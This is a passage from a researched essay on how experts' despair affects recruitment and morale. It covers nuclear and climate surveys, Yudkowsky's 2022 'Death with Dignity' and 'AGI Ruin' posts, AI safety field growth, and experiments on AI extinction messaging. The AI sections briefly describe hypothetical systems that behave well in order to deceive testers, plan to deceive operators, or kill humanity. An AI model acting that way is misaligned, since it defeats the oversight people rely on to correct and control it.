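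In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman (1986) found that students had not become fatalistic over time but had tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not imminent. This can be consistent with the rise in the share expecting annihilation, because that question covered a whole lifetime. An 18-year-old could expect a war at some point in the next fifty years and still see no reason to worry about it this year. Diamond and Bachman suggested that campaigners might have more influence by arguing that war could come soon than by describing how terrible it would be. Boyer and Fiske explained adults' inaction in a similar way. Diamond and Bachman's suggestion is still a guess, because a survey of existing attitudes cannot show how people would respond to a new argument.

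### Ten countries in 2021

In the best-known survey of young people and climate change, *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Their sample was much larger than those of most nuclear surveys. Participants did not know the topic when they agreed to take part, so the survey should not have attracted mainly worried people. Fifty-nine per cent said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

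| Climate change makes me think or feel | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Humanity is doomed | 55.7% |
| Powerless | 56.0% |
| Helpless | 50.9% |
| Despair | 44.2% |
| Hesitant to have children | 39.1% |
| Optimistic | 30.9% |

Hickman and colleagues wrote that they were disturbed by how many young people felt hopeless, but the list of feelings they gave respondents did not include "hopeless". The closest option was "despair".

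Many of the young people who said yes to "humanity is doomed" cannot have meant it as a statement of despair. In India, 74 per cent said yes to it and 46 per cent said that climate change made them feel optimistic, so at least a fifth must have said both. Some people probably use "doomed" to mean "in serious trouble". Others may say yes to most things, since the only other choices were "no" and "prefer not to say". Hickman and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions can encourage agreement, but pointed out that participants agreed with negative statements more often than positive ones.

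An Australian survey distinguishes hopelessness from doubt about one's own influence. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, "hopeless" was among the feelings young people endorsed least, well behind "concerned" and "worried". Yet 71.5 per cent did not believe their own actions were making a difference to climate change. They may have been relying on governments or other people, or they may have been realistic about how much one teenager can do.

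The ten-country survey also gives some reason to doubt that experts are the main source of young people's despair. Among equally worried participants, those who felt more betrayed by governments tended to have more negative thoughts about the future (a correlation of 0.32). Hickman and colleagues argue that government inaction is adding to the distress. A single survey cannot establish this, because gloomy people may also judge governments more harshly. But if government inaction does add to the distress, more careful wording from scientists would not remove that reason for despair.

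Hickman and colleagues did not ask what participants were studying, what work they wanted to do or whether they had joined a campaign. The only question about a major life decision was whether they were hesitant to have children. The results would not show whether a young woman who thinks humanity is doomed had enrolled in a climate science degree or dropped out of school.

### Choosing a degree or a career

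The comment article *I have no future* (2025) argues that climate doomism produces despair that "undermines action". No study seems to have isolated the effect of experts' despair on applications, enrolment or career choices in climate science, public health or arms control. Even the broader question of how climate worry affects students' choice of subject has had little formal study.

The most relevant evidence is a survey of 249 British university students on environmental degrees and 224 on other courses. The environmental students were more anxious about climate change and more likely to consider it in their career plans. Across the whole sample, highly anxious students were also more likely to consider climate change in decisions about careers, money, travel, where to live and whether to have children.

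So anxiety about the climate does not keep everyone away from environmental degrees. The survey is otherwise difficult to interpret. Anxious teenagers may choose these degrees, or the coursework may make calm students anxious. Taking climate change into account could mean either looking for a job in renewable energy or avoiding one in a city that floods. The researchers also measured anxiety, which the nuclear surveys suggest does not reliably indicate despair.

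Surveys of students already in a field also leave out everyone who considered entering it but decided there was no point. *It should not only be technical education* surveyed 157 students of sustainability-related subjects in Helsinki, Warsaw and Uppsala, whose feelings ranged from sadness to hope. These students had all enrolled despite any despair they felt. To learn how many others despair had deterred, researchers would need to find people who had considered the same courses and chosen something else.

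General surveys include too few potential climate scientists to show whether despairing messages discourage them. If two in every thousand young people would ever consider becoming climate scientists, Hickman and colleagues' sample would include about 20 of them, or two per country. Even if a despairing forecast had put off half of them, the national averages would not have changed noticeably.

Enrolment records cover everyone who applied, but they don't show why. Applications to study public health might rise during a pandemic because the subject is in the news, because governments are hiring or because other jobs have disappeared. Any effect of what epidemiologists said on television would be hard to separate from these. A university could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning school-leavers at its open days to hear a despairing, an alarming or a neutral talk from the same scientist,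 and then counting who applied.

### What climate scientists expect and how they feel

In 2024, Damian Carrington of the Guardian contacted every senior author of an IPCC report since 2018 whose details he could find. Common Dreams reports that 383 of 843 replied, though most accounts say 380. About 77 per cent expected at least 2.5 degrees of warming by 2100. Only 6 per cent thought the international target of 1.5 degrees would be met, according to Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*.

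Carrington was struck by the scientists' "personal anguish" and said that many used words such as hopeless, broken and scared. One of them, Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, said it was sometimes "almost impossible not to feel hopeless and broken". Earth.Org's *‘Impossible Not to Feel Hopeless’* (2024) reports that Cerezo-Mota had struggled with depression and considered even 3 degrees of warming a hopeful estimate.

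"Many" does not specify a percentage, and scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. The temperature forecasts do not measure despair either. Someone who expects 3 degrees because governments are failing can still believe that better policies would limit warming to 2 degrees, and that the difference is worth a lifetime's work. The Guardian took this view in an editorial published alongside the results, arguing that "we cannot afford to despair" because people know what to do and renewable energy makes it achievable.

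A scientist who has lost hope may also overestimate how many colleagues have. In a different survey of climate experts, described by the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, respondents predicted future warming and then guessed their peers' predictions. They tended to assume that their peers agreed with them. An expert who tells the public that "we all know it's over" may therefore sincerely believe it but be wrong about what other experts think.

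There is little research on climate scientists' feelings. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) found only about 20 relevant publications, some of them editorials or personal essays. Three of the publications analysed letters from the same project, in which scientists wrote about how climate change made them feel. In one analysis of 43 letters, hopefulness came up 11 times, as often as concern and slightly less often than frustration. Scientists who wrote again some years later mentioned fear, anger and hope more often, but less of their hope was based on specific signs of progress.

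The review also covers a 2021 survey by the journal Nature, which 92 of 233 IPCC authors answered. Of these, 61 per cent said climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress, and 21 per cent felt this way often. Two-thirds took part in climate advocacy. At least a quarter must therefore have been both distressed and active, which is limited but useful evidence against the idea that distress paralyses people.

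How severe the distress looks depends on how researchers measure it. Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, surveyed 249 climate researchers in Chile, which has had severe droughts, fires and floods. Nearly half said they felt distress about climate change frequently or every day, but they averaged only 1.94 on a standard climate anxiety scale that runs from 1 to 5. Fewer than 4 per cent said their worries almost always or always got in the way of their work, though another 27 per cent said they sometimes did. Most of these researchers seem to have been upset by their subject but still able to do their work.

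### Do scientists who lose hope leave?

Nobody seems to have followed climate scientists over time to see whether those who feel hopeless leave the field. The surveys above covered only people who were still working, so they missed anyone who had already quit in despair. One scientist in Calabria and Marks's review said that anyone who let public attacks on the profession get to them was "no longer a climate scientist".

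The same problem affects a seemingly reassuring finding from Chile that older researchers were less anxious than younger ones (a correlation of −0.36). People may grow used to bad news, or the most anxious may leave the field before they grow old. The older researchers may always have been calmer, since older people in general tend to be less anxious about climate change.

Some scientists carry on without hope. Calabria and Marks describe a set of 16 interviews in which some climate scientists had accepted that humanity had lost the battle to stop climate change, and this seemed to bring them a kind of "inner peace". Calabria and Marks think such acceptance can free up energy for useful work, although the interviewer wondered whether it was really resignation. An environmental scientist writing in Big Issue remembers never feeling hopeful about the research, only "Terrified, panicked, paralysed",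 yet finished a PhD and then spent two years on studies meant to guide climate policy. These people had more reasons to keep going than a member of the public who hears the same forecast, because they had a salary, colleagues and a problem they found interesting. Several of those in the review also said they took real pleasure in the science.

Many also distance themselves from what they know. One told interviewers that constantly thinking about climate change would probably leave them in a bad state. In Witte's model this would count as avoidance, but here it seems to help people keep working on the danger, at least for a while. Calabria and Marks warn that the constant effort could eventually lead to burnout, though they present this as a risk, not a finding of the studies.

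Steentjes and Roberts (2024), in *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector*, cite an American study from 2023 that found very high levels of burnout among climate and environmental professionals. Those affected said a main reason was feeling unable to solve the climate crisis, and many felt lonely. This is the most direct evidence that losing faith in one's work damages morale, but it relies on people's own explanations of their exhaustion, and they had many other reasons to be exhausted. Latter, Demski and Capstick (2024), in *Wanting to be part of change but feeling overworked and disempowered*, found that British researchers who wanted to do more about climate change felt they lacked power, but also had heavy workloads and inflexible universities. In conservation, Mongabay's *An epidemic of suffering* (2026) describes low pay, insecure jobs and dependence on unreliable grants, as well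 as grief over dying species.

A few scientists have proposed a moratorium on climate research, at a time when governments were largely ignoring scientists' warnings, according to The Conversation's *Here’s how climate social scientists are finding their way*. An international survey described in UC San Diego's *Climate crisis survey reveals scientists willingness to act and barriers to action* found that scientists in many disciplines were extremely concerned about climate change, and that many had responded by changing how they lived or joining in advocacy and protest.

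In the United States, politics is now a more immediate threat to these careers. According to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*, the Trump administration has cut funding and ordered federal scientists to halt much of their climate research, and agencies have fired some of the staff who spoke out. If many American climate scientists leave over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how many left out of despair rather than because they lost their jobs.

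## The 2022 statements that AI alignment would fail

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of AI for two decades, told his own field, without being asked, that he had lost hope for AI alignment. Climate scientists who had lost hope mostly said so in response to questions from journalists or researchers.

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and above all to stop systems much smarter than people from killing everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, researched this problem for most of its history and now mainly campaigns for governments to halt development of such systems.

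MIRI's leaders were already gloomy. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recounts in a later strategy update.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published his post on LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded, under a title announcing that MIRI had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. In the opening summary, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He argued that since "survival is unattainable", people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

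He did not expect even good research to change the outcome. In one scenario he described, researchers learn to read a system's internal workings well enough to warn that it might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do about it, and nobody knows. They carry on because the warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind.

This is a despair message, but Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to stop working. The first of the post's imaginary questions is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He answered, "Don't be ridiculous." Bendell's "Deep Adaptation" had also combined a hopeless forecast with plenty for readers to do, but Yudkowsky, unlike Bendell, wanted people to keep working on prevention.

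Yudkowsky's post was dated 1 April, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls it "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. When the questioner in the last exchange asks whether it is all a joke, Yudkowsky says "of course", then adds that readers should decide which world they live in by working out what is true. Some readers could not tell what he meant, and one asked whether this was MIRI's policy.

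A colleague at MIRI later explained, after checking with Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, but MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to share his forecast or his way of coping with it. In the colleague's survey of MIRI's researchers a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Three of them therefore gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance, far from "unattainable". Anyone who read only the title and summary would have missed this.

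### "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons on 5 June 2022 in MIRI's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) He said he would settle for a powerful system with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors at all. He thought the field was not on course to achieve even that.

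Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky's central argument is that this won't work for AI, because a sufficiently powerful unaligned system would kill everyone the first time. Developers would therefore have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over when it becomes powerful. He expected many problems to appear only at that stage. For instance, a system might become clever enough to behave well just to deceive the people testing it.

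He also argued that the leading developer could not solve the problem by holding back, because he expected five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. If all the big developers held back together, he said, that would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer chips and software stopped completely everywhere.

Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He predicted failure because he thought people lacked the time and competence to succeed. That forecast leaves more room for action than a claim that alignment is impossible, but the essay gives ordinary readers no obvious way to provide the extra time.

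### Counting in bits

In the April post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that people find it hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chances only takes them "from 0% to 0%". He proposed measuring effort by how much it raises the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Doubling the odds adds one bit to the log odds, however small the odds are, and Yudkowsky counted each bit as one point of dignity.

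| Chance of survival | Odds | After doubling the odds | New chance | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | about 0.2% | 1 | about 0.1 |

The two improvements earn the same dignity, although one saves humanity 150 times as often as the other.

Measuring progress in bits, or doublings of the odds, makes sense when success needs many contributions that each multiply the odds. Starting from a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, five doublings raise it to only about 3 per cent, but ten raise it to just over 50 per cent. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds nearly 17. But if the ten projects behind these doublings could have come in any order, it would be silly to give the last one far more credit than the first. People who looked only at percentage points might never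 start, because the first project would add so little.

Measuring dignity in log odds can also lead to bad decisions. A reader compared a guaranteed 0.5 per cent chance of survival with a gamble that would leave the chance at either 0.1 or 1 per cent, with equal probability. The gamble is better, because it gives humanity a 0.55 per cent chance overall. But averaging the log odds makes it look like a chance of about 0.32 per cent, so someone who maximised dignity would turn it down.

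One defence compares using bits to sensible gambling. Someone who expects to make many more bets should not stake everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling their money, because one loss would leave them with nothing to bet. On this view, people should care about the probability of survival in the long run and use bits only to decide what to do next. This answers the objection reasonably well, provided more opportunities will come.

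### Does this preserve a reason to work?

Someone who cares about survival does not strictly need the new unit. With 8.3 billion lives at stake, even a tiny improvement in the odds is worth a great deal of effort, as with the engineered virus. But hardly anyone could double humanity's odds alone.

Suppose a researcher's career adds a millionth of a bit. If humanity's chance of survival is 25 per cent, that career saves about 1,100 lives on average. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it saves about six. Six lives would still be a fine result, but the same person might do more good as a doctor or by giving money away. Counting in bits hides this difference, because the career is rated as equally valuable in both cases.

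Yudkowsky's own behaviour fits the percentage points better. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked like a roughly even chance, because effort mattered most then. Now that survival looked hopeless, he was taking some time off and "trying a little less hard".

A reader who is unsure whether Yudkowsky is right has a much stronger reason to work than one who is convinced. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that it is 25 per cent. One bit of progress, which doubles the odds of survival, then adds about 1.6 percentage points on average, 16 times what a convinced pessimist would expect. Nearly all of that gain comes from the possibility that the pessimists are wrong. A message of despair therefore removes most of the reason to work only if people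 accept it almost completely.

Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an unpleasant fact is false because everyone would be doomed if it were true. People who do this then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03 per cent. He thought it better to improve the situation in the world as it seems to be and be ready to take advantage of a lucky surprise. A reader can accept this advice and still doubt the overall forecast, although a discouraged reader could easily miss that.

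The new unit's main purpose was emotional. One reader wrote that people who expect to fail can try to change their psychology, which is hard; persuade themselves that they will succeed, which distorts their judgement; or adopt a goal they can reach. Soldiers in a hopeless battle adopt such a goal when they decide to fight to the end instead of expecting a miracle. Dignity is another. It gives people a reason to work if they can care about it for its own sake, but otherwise it is just a new name for a very small chance of success. The altruistic fatalists in Colorado cared about serving humanity in this way while they waited for a nuclear war.

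### Recruits gained and lost

The post evidently turned some readers away from alignment work and helped draw at least one to it. A student about to start a master's degree in computer science at MIT had been deciding with two friends whether to work on AI, and wrote that the post had "singlehandedly" convinced two of the three not to work on AI or alignment. Another reader wrote that the post, together with a report on the failings of existing alignment strategies, had finally persuaded them to try to solve the problem, because they learned that "we can't just expect the experts to save it".

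When experts admit that they are failing, a listener can no longer leave the problem to them, as some Americans left worrying about the bomb to the government in 1946. This may be one way in which an expert's despair recruits people when reassurance would not.

These are statements of intention from people who chose to comment, so they cannot show which reaction was more common. Nobody seems to have checked what either reader did next. But only about 300 people did technical AI safety research full time in 2022, so losing even a few capable students could matter. Students may also be unusually easy to recruit. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that AI researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research than their seniors.

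Other readers worried about burnout and passivity. One found the post so depressing that they wondered whether to give up and live for pleasure, and another said it had brought them to tears. A popular complaint was that trying to die with dignity feels like giving up and would lead people into useless gloom. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but describes Yudkowsky's framing as demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. "Play to your outs" suggests the same small chance as the post but directs attention to winning.

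The critics were probably right that the word "dignity" did some harm and added no information. One suggested replacing it throughout with "heroism", which would have left the forecast just as bleak. Even the MIRI colleague who defended the post would not have recommended its framing to everyone, because people's minds work differently. A researcher might find it a relief to stop expecting success after ten years of disappointment, but a student who has not started yet would get no such relief.

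Yudkowsky seemed more worried about desperate people than passive ones. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, and not to adopt unethical schemes on the grounds that everyone would die otherwise. He argued that such schemes would not work, so people would betray their principles for nothing. One of the Extinction Rebellion activists who stopped trains at Canning Town had reportedly cited predictions of near-term collapse, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right to consider the danger.

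### False hope and honesty

Defenders of pessimism argue that false hope leads researchers to work on the wrong problems. In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that almost everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects they knew would succeed and produce a publishable paper. Another participant in the debate argued that the people most optimistic about an approach keep working on it longest, so overconfident people end up doing most of the work.

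This is a good reason for researchers to judge their own projects harshly, but a weaker reason to tell everyone that survival is impossible, because a researcher can learn that one method will fail without hearing that every other method will too. The claim that pessimists choose better projects is untested, and a pessimist could reject a promising idea too early. Some readers complained that Yudkowsky dismissed most other approaches without saying what their supporters should do instead.

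The argument from honesty is harder to dismiss. An expert who believes that disaster is nearly certain should say so, even if the news discourages people. Yudkowsky also argued on practical grounds that if good people lie to keep others calm, nobody will believe them later, when an unexpected opportunity requires everyone to cooperate. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people and that it had not worked. His colleague objected to any rule that would hold gloomy forecasts to a higher standard than cheerful ones, because both are claims about the same facts. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI likewise called candour "a good default" and a way to make neglected ideas respectable to discuss.

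But honesty requires an expert only to state the forecast, and doesn't require the most discouraging wording. Someone who believes that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival can give that figure, explain the reasons and say how much other experts disagree. The disagreement matters because, as the colleague acknowledged, most people working full time on alignment were far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Another participant made the same point to the MIT student, who had treated Yudkowsky's view as the field's. By this standard the post was not especially candid, because it rounded small chances to zero, announced a strategy MIRI did not have and left readers to work out which parts were jokes.

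An expert's forecast can also depend on what its audience does. A prediction that humanity will not "even try very hard" is partly about the people reading it, so unlike a prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth, it could become more accurate if they believe it. An expert who believes this has no duty to pretend otherwise, but should separate a judgement about how hard the problem is from a guess about how many people will work on it.

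### Morale among alignment researchers

Surveys of alignment researchers show plenty of pessimism but provide little evidence about its effects. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers collected from about 125 researchers in spring 2024. These researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, yet they were still working in it.

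Like the surveys of climate scientists, this one missed anyone who had already left the field, and people can make gloomy forecasts without having low morale. It also took place two years after Yudkowsky's statements, and there was no matching survey from before them, so it cannot show whether they made anyone gloomier.

In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He later became MIRI's executive director. His estimate rose into double figures after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by how well influential people understood the problem, but fell again when the politics got worse. Low odds did not keep him out of the field, though someone who leads a research institute for years is probably unusually persistent.

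MIRI as a whole also continued to help newcomers. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, says it had mentors from MIRI in the winter of 2022–23. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the 58 fellows that winter, later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and employed about 19 people by 2025.

### Did fewer people enter the field?

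The number of people working on AI safety grew quickly after 2022. One count of staff at AI safety organisations, converted to full-time posts, found about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy, in 2022. By 2025 there were about 600 and 500. Training programmes grew too. The table combines that count with figures from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

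| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in AI safety | about 400 | – | – | about 1,100 | – |
| People trained by BlueDot | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | – | – |
| Completed applications to MATS, summer | – | – | 1,184 | 1,454 | 2,210 |

Growth was interrupted in winter 2024–25, when MATS received 878 applications, fewer than in the summers on either side. Application totals also overstate the number of new people. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. That leaves about 1,640 first-time applicants, which is still more than all the applications for summer 2024.

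The headcount is rough. It covers organisations found with the help of an AI search tool, and their staff numbers are estimated from their websites. It misses many academics and Chinese groups, and includes people at some broad research centres who spend little time on catastrophic risk. BlueDot's figures include courses on biosecurity from 2023.

Even so, recruitment did not collapse. A model fitted to the 2022 data predicted 484 technical posts in 2025, and the later count was 620, or 28 per cent more. Comparing the count with this prediction is a slightly better test than a simple comparison of before and after. Some of the difference may come from a more thorough search for organisations, but there is no sign that technical research fell below its earlier trend.

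However, the numbers do not prove that Yudkowsky's statements were harmless, because so much else changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six months after "AGI Ruin". Millions of people could now see what AI could do, which gave those who had considered the danger remote a reason to reconsider. Most people who took a BlueDot course in 2024 had probably come across ChatGPT, but many may never have heard of "Death with Dignity".

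More capable AI also created jobs. Three public bodies founded in Britain, the United States and the European Union in 2023 and 2024 account for about 135 of the posts in the 2025 count, or nearly a fifth of the growth since 2022. Technical research became easier to start, because a newcomer could experiment on an existing language model instead of developing abstract theory about a future system.

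Funding mattered too, and it did not always increase. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays people to work on catastrophic risks, gave out significantly more in 2021 and again in 2022. In April 2023, uncertain of its future income, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. Someone who left AI safety that spring might have done so because of despair or because they lost a grant. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. MATS also expanded, from 60 places in summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) to 120 in summer 2026 (according to MATS), and a larger programme attracts more applicants.

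Most of these changes would have increased entry, so they could hide a deterrent effect. Suppose ChatGPT and new funding quadrupled the number of people who wanted to join, and the 2022 statements put off one in ten of them. Entry would have risen 3.6-fold instead of fourfold, and nobody could have detected the loss from the totals. The totals could also hide a benefit if the statements recruited people. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would have needed to ask people who were considering the field in early 2022 what they had read, then follow both those who joined and those who did not.

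Yudkowsky thought most existing safety research would be useless against a superintelligence, so doubling the number of researchers would not have reassured him much. Warnings about AI had also attracted people who went on to build it. Participants in the debate over his post complained that their community had helped convince Elon Musk of the danger in 2014, and that he had then helped found OpenAI, which they blamed for speeding up the race. One suggested that many people had heard that AI would be powerful but missed the warning that it would be dangerous. Similarly, the atomic scientists' audiences had accepted that the bomb was terrible but concluded that America needed more bombs.

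### MIRI turns to the public

In early 2024 MIRI changed its strategy. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change", although it would still support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. A year later, MIRI (2025) again explained the change, saying that trends in AI were "increasingly pointing to disaster".

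Kraus considers Yudkowsky's pessimism stable since 2022 and reports that Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. But the proposed remedy had changed. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the disaster unless chips and software stopped improving everywhere. MIRI was now asking for a delay long enough for the world to find another way forward. Its message changed from despair to alarm because MIRI was telling people how they might survive.

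The new message also gave outsiders more to act on, since few people can do alignment research but anyone can support a treaty or write to a politician. A treaty has the same weakness as international control of the atomic bomb, because rival governments must agree to it and trust one another's inspections. People who think governments will never do so could find the new message as hopeless as the old one.

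The change is some evidence against the idea that despair makes experts passive. MIRI's leaders lost faith in the work they had done for twenty years and took up work they had little experience of, including writing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it intended to try more things unlike anything it had done before. But its leaders had already given their careers to the problem, and they had an organisation, donors and colleagues to help them change course. The student at MIT had none of these and could choose cryptography instead.

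## Experiments on messages about human extinction from AI

When MIRI shifted its focus to public communication in 2024, there was little evidence on how people respond to a warning that AI could kill everyone. Researchers have now tested news articles, headlines, short slogans and a public lecture. They mostly asked how dangerous people thought AI was or which policies they supported, usually straight after the message. None of the researchers seems to have tested a message that nothing could be done.

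### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI, or none. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

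The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 per cent of the fearful article's readers gave the risk of extinction the top rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, who had read nothing. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of that in the control group. The fearful article would probably have raised perceived risk more if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

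All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Roniger did not think that feeling hopeful explained this slight lead, because frightened people supported regulation more. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more confidence that regulation would work, which is response efficacy applied to a law instead of a personal precaution.

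The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. People who felt afraid were more in favour of a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less so. This makes sense, since someone who has just read that the risk is under control has less reason to stop the work. A reassuring article could therefore increase support for a regulator while reducing support for a pause.

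Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk. People who felt strong fear or strong hope were more likely to report these intentions.

Roniger asked readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and the right statistical analyses were hard to choose. Each tone also had only one article, so the articles may have differed in ways unrelated to fear or hope. As in the Vietnamese experiments on Omicron, the links between feelings and opinions are only correlations. People who see more danger also do not always want more regulation. Roniger noted, for example, that Republicans rated the risk higher but were less supportive of regulating AI.

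### Asking for p(doom) twice

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of existential risks, has surveyed people before and after they read an article or watched a video. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 people this way for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

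A second study, in April 2023, is the closest anyone has come to testing a message that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction. One of its seven media items was Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine, "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down". According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, it raised readers' estimates of the likelihood of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Another Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised them by only about 4 points. Both articles raised concern by the same amount, 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

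Yudkowsky's readers did not seem to give up. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, which reports the rest of the study, measured how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a six-month pause. After Yudkowsky's article, the average rose by 1.5 points out of 10, which tied for the largest increase. Support for a pause was highest, at 54 per cent, after two items from CNN and CNBC that argued specifically for one. But only 50 people saw each item, too few to rank the items with any confidence. The title of Yudkowsky's article also named a remedy, so the article was a message of alarm rather than despair.

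A more basic problem is that everyone in these studies saw a warning, so nobody knows how far the answers would have moved without one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea. Researchers asked roughly 500 Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. The ten real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 points on average. Two of them did worse than the dummy, which people also rated the third most compelling of the eleven.

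An appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader of the results pointed out that the appeal gave 5 per cent as an example of experts' estimates, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 per cent at the start. The figure may have reassured them, much as Akesson and colleagues' figures for COVID-19 reassured people who had thought the virus far more infectious than it was. In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their p(doom) as raised it.

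People report much bigger changes when researchers ask them directly whether a text affected them. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading about AI for around three minutes. Some may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to an audience at Harvard, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Average p(doom) rose from about 50 to 57 per cent. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.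 None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, surveyed people who had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. The audience rated extinction as more likely after the event, but the question told them to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so a high answer did not mean that extinction was unavoidable. The audience also still thought extinction worth preventing. After the event, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, up from 93 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The survey did not ask how much they thought intervention would help.

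### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings worry less about despair than about distraction from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this concern with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about extinction from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ mainly in content.

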